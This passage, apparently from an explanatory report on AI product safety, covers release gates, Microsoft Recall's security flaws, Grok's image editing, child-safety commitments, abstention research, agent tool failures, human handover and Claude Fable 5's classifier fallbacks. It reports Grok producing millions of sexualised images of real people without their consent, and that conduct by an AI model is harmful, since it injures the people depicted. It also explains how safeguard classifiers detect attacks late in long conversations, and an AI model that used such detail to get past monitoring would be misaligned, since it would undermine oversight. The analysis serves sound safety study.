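The people who approve a release should ask whether the evidence is about the product being released. According to Kroll and colleagues, Boeing argued to regulators that a subsystem's success in a military tanker was sufficient evidence for the 737 MAX-8, but the system in the new aircraft differed in key ways that pilots didn't know about. A series of fatal accidents followed. An AI company would make a similar mistake if it approved the pharmacy assistant because the model had done well as a general chatbot.

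The gate also has to bring together what different people know. Before the Challenger launch in 1986, some people at NASA and its contractors knew that a rubber seal could fail in the cold. A written record of who objected and how the decision-maker answered makes warnings more likely to reach senior managers.

The baseline practices in the Partnership on AI's guidance include deciding when not to release a model. The Partnership also asks companies to revisit the whole process after a significant update, such as adding images to a product that only handled text. A team can easily overlook this because an update to a popular product doesn't feel like a launch.

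The monitoring plan sets numerical thresholds for acting on the remaining doubts. For example, the pharmacy could decide that if pharmacists cancel more than five of the assistant's renewals in one day, the assistant will stop ordering and only collect requests for the pharmacists to handle.

### Microsoft Recall

On 20 May 2024 Microsoft announced Recall, a feature for a new line of Windows PCs that periodically takes a snapshot of the screen and uses AI to make everything the user has seen searchable. Before customers were due to get it on 18 June, outside researchers found that someone with access to a PC could get at any user's screenshots, even without administrator rights, according to the Ars Technica article *Microsoft is reworking Recall after researchers point out its security problems*. They also found that Recall did little or nothing to remove sensitive information from what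 it stored.

In *7th June 2024*, a programmer's link blog, Willison (2024) welcomed Microsoft's decision to add encryption "beyond just disk encryption". Disk encryption protects the files on a laptop stolen while switched off. Once the owner signs in, programs on the machine can read the files, including any malicious ones.

Hazard analysis should have caught this. An analyst who started from the loss "someone else reads everything the user has looked at" would have asked which programs and people could open Recall's data store. Microsoft's own security procedure, by then almost 20 years old, includes threat modelling, in which teams ask the same question about every component. Outsiders can't tell whether the Recall team missed the risk or knowingly accepted it. If the team accepted it, the release gate failed as well.

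On 7 June 2024, Microsoft announced in *Update on the Recall preview feature for Copilot+ PCs* that Recall would be off unless the user turned it on. Recall would also encrypt its search index and decrypt snapshots only after the user signed in with Windows Hello, the system's face, fingerprint or PIN check. Six days later, Microsoft dropped the June release date and said that volunteer testers would get the feature first.

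By September Microsoft had redesigned the storage. *Update on Recall security and privacy architecture* (2024) describes the new version, which processes snapshots in an isolated area of memory that even an administrator can't open. A security chip in the PC protects the encryption keys. Access times out, and the software limits repeated attempts to get in. A filter, on by default, reduces how often Recall stores passwords and card numbers. If the software detects tampering with its security settings, it restores the secure defaults. Users can also remove Recall entirely.

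Microsoft said that its own attack team had spent months reviewing and testing the feature, that an outside firm had done the same, and that it had completed an impact assessment. It did not publish the findings. At the end of October it was still working on delivering the changes.

Some risk remains. After set-up, Recall accepts a PIN in place of the face or fingerprint scan in case the sensor breaks, so a partner who knows the PIN may be able to see the screen history. Opting in also protects only the owner of the PC. A friend whose private message appears on the screen hasn't agreed to have it recorded. Still, the main faults came to light before ordinary customers had Recall, so Microsoft delayed the launch and those faults didn't expose customers' screen history.

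### Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, has a public account on the social network X, which xAI also owns. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress people in photographs. Fatimah (2026), in *Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images*, traced this to a new feature that let users alter images. The account posted the results publicly, where the woman pictured and anyone she knew could see them.

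On 31 December Musk shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini, and use of the feature rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the nine days before. They used two AI models to classify 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 41% of the total, or 1.8 million, most likely contained sexualised imagery of women.

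The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reported that the Center classed 12,995 of them as sexualised. The Center classed 101 as sexualised images of children. Scaled up to the whole period, that gives about three million sexualised images and about 23,000 sexualised images of children, though sampling error alone means the number for children could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000. The Center's definition included people in swimwear, and neither count shows how many of the people had consented. Even if both counts were several times too high, hundreds of thousands of sexualised images would remain.

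Hazard analysis should have caught this one too, because sexual deepfakes were already a well-known abuse. One of the largest forums for them hosted 43,000 videos at its peak in 2023. The analysts would only have had to consider harm to the people in the photographs as well as to users. A sensible requirement would have been that Grok must not undress or sexualise real people without their consent.

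Testing against that requirement would have taken far fewer than 300,000 trials. A tester who uploaded ten ordinary photographs and typed the obvious request would very probably have seen the problem within a morning. The public record doesn't show what xAI tested, and the company didn't answer the reporters' questions.

Posting every result publicly by default made the harm much worse, and monitoring could have limited it. The account went from about 35,000 images a day to about 490,000. An alarm at five times the normal volume, with a rule to suspend editing until someone had investigated, could have worked in the first day or two. At the Center's estimated rate, each hour of delay meant about 11,000 more sexualised images.

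X first restricted image creation on 8 January, limiting it to people who paid for certain premium features. This greatly reduced the number of images, but paying users could still create images that undressed strangers. The following week X said that nobody could use the Grok account to make images of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis. Conger and colleagues found that the account then largely ignored requests for bikinis but still produced images of women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. X's rule addressed clothing, although the harm came from sexualising people without their consent.

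Sources give conflicting accounts of the separate Grok app. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, says that xAI also restricted images of real people in revealing clothing in the app at the time. On 22 January, Conger and colleagues reported that the app and website still let users generate sexual content in private, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* said that the app reportedly still undressed real people. Reuters also found that Grok made sexualised images when users explicitly said that the subjects had not consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. Further restrictions followed for UK users, including a block on generating pornography with the app.

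UK law already required something close to a hazard analysis. *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes* (Mann, 2026) lists the duties that Ofcom is examining, including updating the risk assessment before any significant change to the service. As of October 2026, Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law.

### The Thorn commitments

Many of xAI's competitors had promised in April 2024 to design their products to guard against child sexual abuse. Thorn, a nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, and All Tech Is Human, a group that promotes responsible technology, organised the commitments. Thorn (2024) named nine companies: Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. Amazon and Invoke have since joined. The 2025 progress report does not list xAI among the participants.

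The companies promised to remove abuse material from their training data, stress-test their models, mark AI-generated images and videos so that investigators can recognise them, and check for abuse after release. They also agreed to address the risk of having adult pornography and ordinary pictures of children in the same training set. Both are legal to hold, but a model trained on them may combine the two.

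Meta pointed out that US federal law forbids creating such material, even to test a safety system. A company therefore can't test for this hazard by asking its model for the forbidden images and counting how often it produces them.

Portnoff's *Safety by Design Three-Month Progress Report* says that Thorn and All Tech Is Human recommended reports every three months, but some companies agreed only to annual ones. The first annual report came out in October 2025. Companies could fill in a survey or point to documents they had already published, and Thorn did not audit the survey answers or the documents. Thorn described the gap between a company's commitments and its practice only if the company agreed. Four companies agreed to this for stress-testing and the marking of images: Civitai, Invoke, Metaphysic and Mistral AI.

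Those four entries are the most informative. None of the four had checked whether its method of marking images would withstand attempts to remove the mark. Metaphysic, which makes video for film studios, had done two dry runs of stress-testing but had not yet made it a regular part of development. Mistral AI reported auditing 100% of its datasets for abuse material, but according to a footnote, it had used a general filter for sexual content. Abuse images can look different from other pornography, and some show no nudity at all, so the filter may miss them even when it is run on all the data.

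In its summary of the year, Thorn reports that companies blocked hundreds of thousands of attempts to generate harmful content and removed hundreds of models built to make abuse imagery. It concludes that safety by design works when companies do it rigorously, but blocked attempts are weak evidence for that without the number that got through. Thorn also found almost no marking of images from openly released models, and no meaningful measures to stop people using AI agents or coding tools to build "nudifier" apps.

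The commitments produced some real work and some useful disclosures, mostly from the companies that let Thorn compare their practice with their promises. Thorn's *2026 mid-year update* (2026) covers its research and detection tools but gives no new account of the companies' progress.

### What a reviewer could ask to see

Critics can fairly say that a company may call almost anything safe by design. Microsoft's June 2024 post announcing the first repairs to Recall has a section headed "Secure by design and secure by default". Kelts and Sharma worry that companies will tick boxes, and Kroll and colleagues warn of "symbolic compliance", in which an organisation follows risk-management procedures without reducing risk.

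A reviewer can make the norm less vague by asking for specific things, starting with a dated hazard analysis. For Grok, the reviewer would want the version from before the editing feature went live, and would check whether it considered the people in the photographs. Ofcom seems to take a similar approach, since in October 2026 it also opened an investigation into whether Meta had adequately assessed the risks of Instagram Instants before launching it.

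The reviewer could then pick one hazard and trace how the product handles it. For the stopped medicine at the pharmacy, the reviewer should find a requirement, code in the ordering system, a test of that code and the test result. If the trail ends at a sentence in the system prompt, the reviewer has found a weakness.

Test reports should give the number of trials and failures, how the testers chose the prompts, who or what graded the answers, and when the company set its threshold. "We tested extensively" could mean 300 trials or 300,000. Without a failure, 300 trials can rule out a failure rate of about one in 100, and 300,000 can rule out about one in 100,000. The records of the release gate should show who had the authority to block a release and whether anyone has ever used it. If the gate has approved 40 launches out of 40, the reviewer should ask to see one that it changed, though the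 company may just be very careful.

Standards bodies are trying to write such demands down. Thorn and the UK AI Security Institute published a protocol on AI-generated child abuse material in December 2025. Thorn (2025) says its standards work aims to make safety measures "measurable and auditable". IEEE, the engineering association, has a draft recommended practice on the same subject.

The reviewer should also test the product, because a company can write a persuasive hazard analysis the week before an audit but will struggle to add a working fallback in that time. She can set up a new PC and check whether Recall is off. She can also ask the pharmacy's engineers to disconnect the safeguard classifier in a test copy and see whether the assistant stops placing orders.

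## What a model or agent should do when it cannot do the task

Disconnecting a safeguard shows how a product copes when a part fails, but more often every part works and the task is too hard. For example, a patient might ask a pharmacy's AI assistant whether she can take a new painkiller with her blood-pressure tablets, a question the model would get right only some of the time. The model can answer anyway, or it can decline, which researchers call abstention. Abstention can be the simplest kind of graceful degradation within a single task.

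### When to abstain

Suppose a correct answer scores 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and abstaining scores 0. If the model is right with probability p, answering scores p − k(1 − p) on average, which is more than zero when p > k/(1 + k). If a wrong answer about painkillers does four times as much harm as a right one does good, then k = 4, and the model should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right.

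Abstaining has value if it leads to something useful, such as passing the question to a pharmacist who replies within the hour. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses k points, and this fallback is worth c points. A model that is correct with probability p should then answer only if p − k(1 − p) > c, or p > (k + c)/(1 + k). With k = 4, raising c from 0 to 0.4 raises the threshold from 0.80 to 0.88. The model should therefore answer by itself less often when the fallback is better.

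Most tests of AI models give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for everything else. That makes both k and c zero, so the threshold is also zero, and guessing raises a model's expected score whenever the guess has any chance of being right.

### Risk and coverage

Coverage is the share of questions that a model answers, and risk is the share of those answers that are wrong. Raising the threshold lowers coverage, and it should also lower risk. A graph of risk against coverage at every threshold is called a risk-coverage curve. Here are three points on an invented one, for 1,000 questions with k = 4:

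| Threshold | Answers | Wrong answers | Coverage | Risk | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 300 | 100% | 30% | −500 |
| Medium | 600 | 60 | 60% | 10% | 300 |
| High | 200 | 4 | 20% | 2% | 180 |

The high threshold has the lowest risk but not the best score, because it withholds 400 answers, 86% of which are right. A company could truthfully advertise a 2% error rate for this model without mentioning that it does not answer four out of five questions.

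A company that can't put a number on k can decide on the highest risk it will accept and look for a threshold that meets it, as *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) does. Moving the threshold normally improves either risk or coverage at the expense of the other, but a better way of selecting answers can improve both. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) first filtered Qwen3-14B's answers by asking the model whether each one was correct. They then trained a separate selector on 8,000 of the model's answers, marked right or wrong. On a set of trivia questions, this raised coverage from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered risk from 23.0% to 14.5%.

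### When the model's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on the true probability p, but the product has only an estimate. An estimate is well calibrated if, among answers with a confidence of 90%, about 90% are right. If only 70% are right, a model following the rule with k = 4 still gives those answers, and each one loses half a point on average.

If a model is predictably overconfident, engineers can test it on questions with known answers and correct its estimates, such as by treating 90% confidence as 70%. This won't help if the model is equally confident in its right and wrong answers. The correction may also stop working when the questions change. Terven and colleagues fitted their correction on the trivia questions and then tested it on a second set, where the selector still beat the filter but did worse than a system that never answers. At the pharmacy, a correction based on common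 painkillers might fail for a rare drug, when the patient most needs the model to abstain.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) found that the wording of a prompt affected how often small open models abstained far more than the confidence threshold it stated. The study tested 12 versions of these models, with a prompt that told the model to abstain if its chance of being right was below the threshold. At a threshold of 0.75, the models abstained on 20% of questions. Adding a line that restricted the reply to an answer or "I abstain" raised the rate to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 should have increased abstention, but it lowered the rate by 0.8 percentage points. The threshold still had little effect when the prompt also supplied the probability that an answer was correct.

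Larger models follow the threshold in their instructions better, though not well. Moon recounts an experiment by Kalai and colleagues in which four frontier models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at 0.75 and 0.9 all four scored worse than they would have by never answering. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that an 80-billion-parameter Qwen model weighted its own confidence about one and a half times as heavily as the threshold it was given.

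A company can instead apply the threshold in ordinary code outside the model, as Terven and colleagues did. Raising the threshold then can't increase the number of answers. Whether the right answers get through still depends on calibration, and Moon's version also did poorly at one threshold when the question set changed.

### Training a model to fall back

Another option is to train the model to make the decision itself. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, and training strengthens whatever earned a reward. The usual reward is 1 for success and 0 for anything else, which teaches the model to guess. In *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a fallback and 0 for an error. This is the formula above with k = 0, so the model should attempt a problem only when its chance of success is above c.

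Standard training algorithms often go wrong with this reward. Arora and colleagues built a maze in which a small neural network could try for a distant goal or walk to a safe square nearby. When the safe square was worth 0.4, two common algorithms soon trained the network to walk to it every time. At first the network reached the goal in about one attempt in five, so the safe square gave a higher average reward. Once the network stopped trying for the goal, it had no successes to learn from. When the safe square was worth only 0.1, one of the algorithms produced a network that never used it.

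Their own method, GracefulRL, maximises a different quantity:

(1 − c) log P(success) + c log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm of a number close to zero is a large negative number, so training keeps pushing the model away from a success rate of zero. If the error rate stays the same, going from 1% success to 2% improves this quantity as much as going from 40% to 80%. Under the ordinary average reward, the second improvement would count 40 times as much as the first.

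GracefulRL was tested on two small Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, trained on maths problems from DAPO-Math-17K. Each problem came with one of five instructions, ranging from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful and not guessing (c = 0.8). The baseline was RLCR, which trains a model to state its confidence along with its answer, and answers below a confidence threshold were discarded. Over four sets of test problems, models trained with GracefulRL got more answers right at the same error rate. RLCR was a weak baseline for the smaller model, which only ever stated a confidence of 0, 0.1 or 0.2 after RLCR training.

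The most striking result is for the 4-billion-parameter model on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition. It got 79.1% of the problems wrong with the boldest instruction and 8.9% wrong with the most cautious, while its success rate fell by only 3.1 percentage points. This means it solved at most 20.9% of the problems with the boldest instruction. With the most cautious, it solved at most 17.8% and declined at least 73%.

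Anyone who has to check the answers would much prefer the cautious version, but it still answered too often. Declining earned a reward of 0.8, so answering was worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 80%, and at most two-thirds of the answers it gave were right. Its reward averaged at most 0.76 per problem, less than the 0.80 it would have earned by declining every problem.

The logarithms may be part of the reason. Suppose the model would solve a problem with probability q, and q is below c. The formula is then highest when the model attempts the problem a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − q) of the time. With q = 0.2 and c = 0.8, that fraction is one in four, whereas under the threshold rule the model would never attempt the problem.

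Arora and colleagues also trained a model to play Minesweeper, where a single bad move can't be undone. Hitting a mine counted as an error, and surviving without clearing the board counted as a fallback. On 500 new boards, rewarding the fallback with 0.5 instead of nothing raised the success rate from 67.4% to 77.4% and cut the error rate from 17.0% to 6.0%. They suspect that caution kept the model in positions it could still win. The model with no reward for surviving made most of its errors late in the game, when a gamble was its only chance of a reward.

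Some of the caution carried over to other subjects. AbstentionBench includes questions from fields such as history and medicine that nobody can answer reliably. Its F1 score, from 0 to 1, rises when a model declines those questions and falls when it declines others. The maths-trained model scored 0.677 at its most cautious, compared with 0.590 for a standard Qwen model of the same size.

All these models are small, and Arora and colleagues did not try the method on coding agents or long tasks. Terven and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, with an ordinary algorithm and only 504 questions, and found no consistent gain. For now, a separate selector is easier for a company to add, because it doesn't require retraining the main model.

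### When an agent's tools fail

An agent that reasons well can still get stuck because it depends on tools that other people run, such as a map service or a pharmacy's ordering system. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common format for requests and replies. *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults* (Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when those tools break in realistic ways.

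They analysed 57,240 discussions from 1,774 public MCP projects, mostly bug reports and proposed fixes, and used a language model to identify and classify the failures. Then they wrote a program that sits between an agent and its tools and introduces faults in the same proportions. About 71% were plain error messages. The rest were wrong or garbled results, long delays and requests that got no reply. About 91% were permanent, so the tool would stay broken until someone repaired it. People are more likely to report lasting faults than passing ones, so this mix is harsher than agents would normally meet.

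The experiment used 25 tasks, two open-weight OpenAI models with 20 and 120 billion parameters, and three agent frameworks, which are the programs that pass messages between a model and its tools. With three repeats, and two fault-free conditions for comparison, that made 1,350 runs, of which 450 had faults switched on. An AI grader's score for task completion fell from 8.08 out of 10 without faults to 3.23 with them. Yet the agents still finished 420 of the 450 runs. Iannillo and colleagues sorted the results into six categories:

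| Category | What the agent did | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Unaffected | Gave an answer about as good as without faults | Listed AI conferences from memory after the tool refused access |
| Partial degradation | Gave an incomplete or partly wrong answer | Mixed retrieved facts about fruit with remembered ones |
| Graceful degradation | Reported that the tool was unavailable and offered another approach | Could not search a map for nearby places |
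| Tool bypass | Gave a plausible answer with no evidence from the tools | Converted units from memory |
| Catastrophic completion | Finished, but with nothing useful | Declined to consult the I Ching |
| Non-completion | Crashed or ran out of time or turns | Kept asking for car prices after the tool denied access |

Partial degradation was the most common outcome, at 56% of runs, and the most worrying for a user, who can't tell which facts about the fruit came from the database. Tool bypass made up 6%, but it was nearly as common without faults, so the faults caused little of it.

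The average score is a poor measure of graceful degradation. The agent that admitted it couldn't search the map got zero on every measure, while the one that listed conferences from memory got 9.4. When a tool is permanently broken, no agent can earn full marks on some tasks, so part of the fall to 3.23 was unavoidable.

The larger model tolerated faults no better than the smaller one. It kept no larger a share of its fault-free score and finished slightly fewer runs, 91.1% against 95.6%. Two models from one family are too few to show whether size helps, and the margin of error allows for a modest difference either way. The framework may matter more than model size, though the evidence for that is only suggestive.

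In the reasoning that Iannillo and colleagues examined, the agents never worked out that a fault was permanent. They changed a detail and tried again, or switched to a similar tool. One agent called the same failing tool 12 times in a row. Ordinary code in the framework could prevent this by marking the tool as broken after the third identical error, stopping further calls and telling the user.

*Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents can find another way to do a task when their first approach fails. Its benchmark has 830 questions about databases and 4,450 functions for answering them. When an agent calls a suitable function, the benchmark can disable that function and tell the agent to try a different one. Every question remains solvable by another route, which makes the score a fairer measure here. With functions disabled, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from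 60.5% to 38.4%, and Gemini 2.0 Flash's from 71.4% to 41.1%.

The main difficulty was finding the right function. In 53% to 66% of the failures, depending on the model, the right function never appeared in the agent's search results. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen 2.5 just three functions to choose from, disabling one made little difference. A designer can list a substitute for each important tool in advance so that the agent doesn't have to search for one.

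The study also tested whether agents would give up when every correct route was removed. Llama 3.3 often did, but Qwen 2.5 tended to keep trying until it ran out of turns. These models are far behind today's best, so the percentages are out of date. But in this study too, larger models got more answers right overall and were no more resilient when a function failed.

### Layered fallback chains

Designers can also settle the order of the fallbacks before anything fails. Tong, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *JW-ASTClaw*, describe such a chain for a solar telescope at Ganyu in China. Normally a language model on a remote server reads reports on cloud, image quality and solar flares, and decides what the telescope should observe next. The chain has four levels:

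| Level | What makes the decisions | When it takes over |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The remote model | Normal operation |
| 1 | A smaller model at the station | The remote model is out of reach |
| 2 | The telescope's older scheduler, which follows fixed rules | The local model fails too |
| 3 | A human observer | The scheduler fails as well |

A monitoring program keeps calling the remote model. After three failed calls in a row, each with a five-second limit, it moves the system to level 1, and the switch takes less than a minute. One successful call moves it back. The system loses some function with each step down the chain. The old scheduler, for example, only distinguishes "clear" from "cloudy" and can't react to a flare, but it had already run the telescope for two and a half years.

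The model can't operate the hardware directly, and a dangerous command would have to get past six layers of protection. The model's instructions restrict what it should output. Software then checks the format of each command, the old scheduler checks it against physical limits, and each subsystem checks its own settings. Electronic protection circuits and mechanical stops are the last two layers.

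Level 1 is the weakest part of the design. The station didn't yet have the hardware to run the local model properly, so nobody had measured how well it performs. The monitoring program detects only when the remote model doesn't respond. If the model gives a bad command, the safety checks will stop it if it is dangerous but may allow it if it is harmless and useless, such as pointing the telescope at a quiet part of the Sun during a flare. The old scheduler is both a fallback and one of the six safety layers, so a fault in it would disable both at once.

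A chain of fallbacks is easier to build if the model has less to do. *Less Is More* (Oliveira, 2026) describes a word game for Android that runs a small language model on the phone itself. In the first design, the model wrote whole puzzles. After five days of broken formatting and words of the wrong length, the model only wrote three short hints for a word from a prepared list, and the game had a fixed fallback if that failed.

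The telescope can pause for a minute between levels, but a moving vehicle has to reach a safe state before it pauses. A system can also fall back because of danger when nothing has failed, as when a company passes a risky request to a weaker model.

### Handing over to a person

*Finishing the Task Is Not Enough* (2026) does not count calling for a person as a fallback. In its example, an agent that registers patients in an emergency department runs into a fault. Taking the patient's name aloud and storing the details locally counts as a fallback because the registration moves forward, but reassuring the patient until staff arrive does not. This definition is stricter than the usual one, though it is true that telling a patient "a pharmacist will contact you" is a fallback only if a pharmacist then contacts them.

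That pharmacist needs to know where things stand. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists five things that an agent should pass on, which at the pharmacy might look like this:

| What to pass on | Example |
|---|---|
| The original request, word for word | "My little blue ones are gone" |
| Progress so far | The record lists two blue tablets, and the assistant has ordered neither |
| The reason for stopping | The assistant can't tell which one the patient means |
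| The state to resume from | A renewal form, complete except for the medicine |
| A suggested next step, labelled as a suggestion | Ring the patient and ask what the tablets are for |

The exact words matter because a summary can lose something important, as Summer Yue's agent lost its instruction to wait. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) sets out a test for this problem in handovers between AI agents, where the second agent gets the first one's note but not the full policy behind it. If the note turns a prohibition into a mild caution, the second agent has no other way to learn of the prohibition. *Handoff Debt* (2026), on coding agents, separates recorded facts, such as which files have changed, from the previous agent's notes. The pharmacist should likewise see "no order sent" in the ordering system's log rather than rely on the model's account.

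Microsoft's Copilot Studio and Salesforce's Agentforce already pass on the conversation history when they hand a conversation to a human representative, and Intercom's Fin can add a summary. But a busy representative may not read a history of 40 messages, and *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (2026) found no evidence that any of these products checks whether the representative has understood the information.

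Passing a request to a person also requires that someone be available to handle it. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant handles 10,000 requests a day and passes on 2% of them. At six minutes each, those 200 requests take 20 hours, a day's work for about three pharmacists. If the assistant goes down completely, all 10,000 requests need a person, which takes 1,000 hours and more than 140 pharmacists. The pharmacy can't keep that many in reserve, so its plan needs to set out which patients come first, such as those who will run out of medicine that day.

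As with the email assistant, the designers have to decide what happens if nobody replies. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (2026) lets an agent ask a person a question and use a default answer if the person doesn't reply in time. A default answer would be fine for choosing between two delivery slots, but for a question about a dose, the default should be to send nothing. The protocol also treats a sudden rise in the abstention rate as a warning sign, since it may mean that a tool or some information is missing.

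### Keeping people in practice

A person may be available but unable to do the job. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) warns that people who see only unusual cases and serious failures lack the feel for the work that they would get from handling routine cases. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) describes a vicious circle in which people lose the skill to take over and so depend even more on the automation.

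*The Institutional Window* (2026) puts this into a formula. Let π be the share of cases in which the AI fails, φ the skill a person gains from working on one of those failures, and γ the skill she loses for each case she doesn't work on. To keep her skill constant, she must work on at least this share of all cases:

h = γ/(φπ + γ)

Improving the AI makes it harder to keep the human fallback in practice. Suppose one AI failure teaches her 100 times as much as she forgets by not working on a case. To keep her skill, she needs to work on about 9% of cases if the AI fails in 10% of them, half if it fails in 1%, and about 91% if it fails in 0.1%.

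The result depends heavily on the assumption that people learn only from the AI's failures. If checking a correct answer teaches a tenth as much as handling a failure, the 91% drops to about 9%. But people may defer to the AI instead of checking its answers carefully. *The Institutional Window* cites a 2023 study in which AI suggestions misled inexperienced readers of medical images, whose share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The study doesn't show how fast people forget, but someone who defers to the AI probably doesn't get much practice.

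Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that developers should treat the needs of human overseers as equal in importance to the agent's abilities. *Intelligent AI Delegation* proposes that the software deliberately send people some of the work, including tasks chosen to stretch junior staff. The pharmacy could do this by having its pharmacists handle one morning's renewals a month on their own, before seeing any of the assistant's suggestions. That would use some of the staff time the pharmacy bought the assistant to save.

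## Passing risky requests to a weaker model: the case of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026, with safeguards that pass requests on certain topics to a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8. Most fallbacks take over when something breaks or a task is too hard, but this one is for requests where a more capable answer could be dangerous. Fable 5 is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In April, Anthropic had restricted a similar model, Claude Mythos Preview, to a small group of organisations.

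### From request to answer

When a user gives Fable 5 a server's log files and asks how an intruder got in, the request goes through a two-stage cybersecurity check described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026). First, a probe screens all traffic by reading the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. If the probe flags a conversation as suspicious, a separate language model checks it too, and the combined results determine whether to block. Anthropic therefore doesn't have to run a second language model on every request.

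The classifiers check everything that Fable 5 reads, including files, search results and its memory of earlier conversations. A fragment of malicious code in the log could therefore trigger them even though the user's own question was harmless. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, they cover four areas:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building attack tools
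- biology and chemistry that could serve both medicine and weapons
- distillation, which means extracting Claude's abilities to train another model
- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing AI chips.

When the classifiers block a request, the app runs it again on an Opus model in the same conversation. The app notifies the user of the switch and labels the answer with the model that wrote it. The conversation then stays on Opus until the user switches back. If she returns to Fable 5, the app may fall back to Opus again, because the message that triggered the block is still in the conversation. She can also turn off automatic switching, so that a blocked request pauses the conversation and she decides what to do.

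Passing risky requests to a weaker model protects the public only if that model is much worse at the dangerous task. Opus 4.8 was much worse than Mythos 5 at cybersecurity. Anthropic gave its models crashes in an old version of Firefox and asked them to build working attacks in a simplified test environment. Mythos 5 without safeguards succeeded in 88.4% of trials, and Opus 4.8 succeeded in 8.8%.

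A long attack can start out looking like ordinary work, so the switch to the weaker model may come late. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks on a browser component, the classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic reports that when it set the classifiers to block such tasks outright, Fable 5 made no progress on them.

### Refusal by default for developers

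Claude's programming interface (API), which companies use to build their own products, instead returns a refusal when a request is blocked, unless the developer has set up a fallback. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as a normal response, not an error, with a marker and usually a category such as "cyber". If the block comes before any output, the response contains no text, so a carelessly written program could show the customer a blank reply.

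The developer can let Anthropic choose the fallback model or name up to three models, which the system tries in order. Refusal is a sensible default for developers, because a pharmacy that has tested its assistant only with Fable 5 has no evidence of how the assistant behaves with Opus 4.8. Anthropic's apps can switch models by default because Anthropic runs the whole product and can tell the user about the switch.

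The fallback runs only when a classifier blocks a request. If Fable 5 is overloaded or has a server error, the developer gets the error. If the fallback model is overloaded, the developer gets the original refusal. Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity on the fallback model, or blocked requests will end in refusals at busy times. The feature also depends on where the developer buys access. According to *Fallbacks*, part of the documentation for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, the institute's fallback setting has no effect on batch requests or on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds that it lists.

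### A different fallback for each topic

Anthropic has since varied the arrangement by model and topic. This table combines its help page for Fable 5 with Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, and shows which model answers a blocked request in the apps:

| Topic | Fable 5 and 5.1 | Opus 5 | Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive cybersecurity | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.8 |
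| Dual-use biology | Opus 5 | No fallback; safeguards similar to Opus 4.8's | Opus 5 |
| Building frontier AI models | An Opus model | No fallback | Opus 5 |
| Extracting the model's reasoning | An Opus model | None; the request fails | None; the request fails |

Opus 5 has no biology fallback because Anthropic judged it less capable than Fable 5 at long research tasks that could lead to significant risk. Opus 5.5 is more capable in biology than Opus 5, so Anthropic gave it classifiers similar to Fable 5's. As a result, Opus 5 can directly answer some questions about viruses that would trigger a fallback in a stronger model.

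The outright block on extracting reasoning also makes sense. While a biologist can use a weaker model's answer about a virus, a weaker model's reasoning would still benefit someone collecting Claude's reasoning to train a rival. In the API, Anthropic recommends no fallback for reasoning extraction on any model and tells developers to change the prompt instead.

### The safety margin

Because every classifier makes mistakes, Anthropic set its classifiers to block some probably harmless requests so that fewer dangerous ones get through. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls these probably harmless requests the "safety margin". Fable 5's margin was much larger than that of any earlier Claude model.

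In a later post, Anthropic sorted cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware. They should also block high-risk work that professionals do legitimately, such as breaking into a client's network to test it, because Anthropic can't yet tell who has permission. The safety margin mostly affects lower-risk work, such as finding flaws that other models can find too. Anthropic expects to allow many of these requests but still blocks a large fraction. Debugging and reading security logs should go through, though the classifiers wrongly flag some of those requests.

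A wider margin catches more dangerous requests but also flags more harmless ones. As an invented example, suppose users send 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are dangerous. With a narrow margin, the classifier catches 95% of the dangerous requests and flags 1% of the harmless ones. With a wide margin, it catches 99% and flags 4%.

| | Narrow margin | Wide margin |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous requests caught | 950 | 990 |
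| Dangerous requests missed | 50 | 10 |
| Harmless requests flagged | 9,990 | 39,960 |
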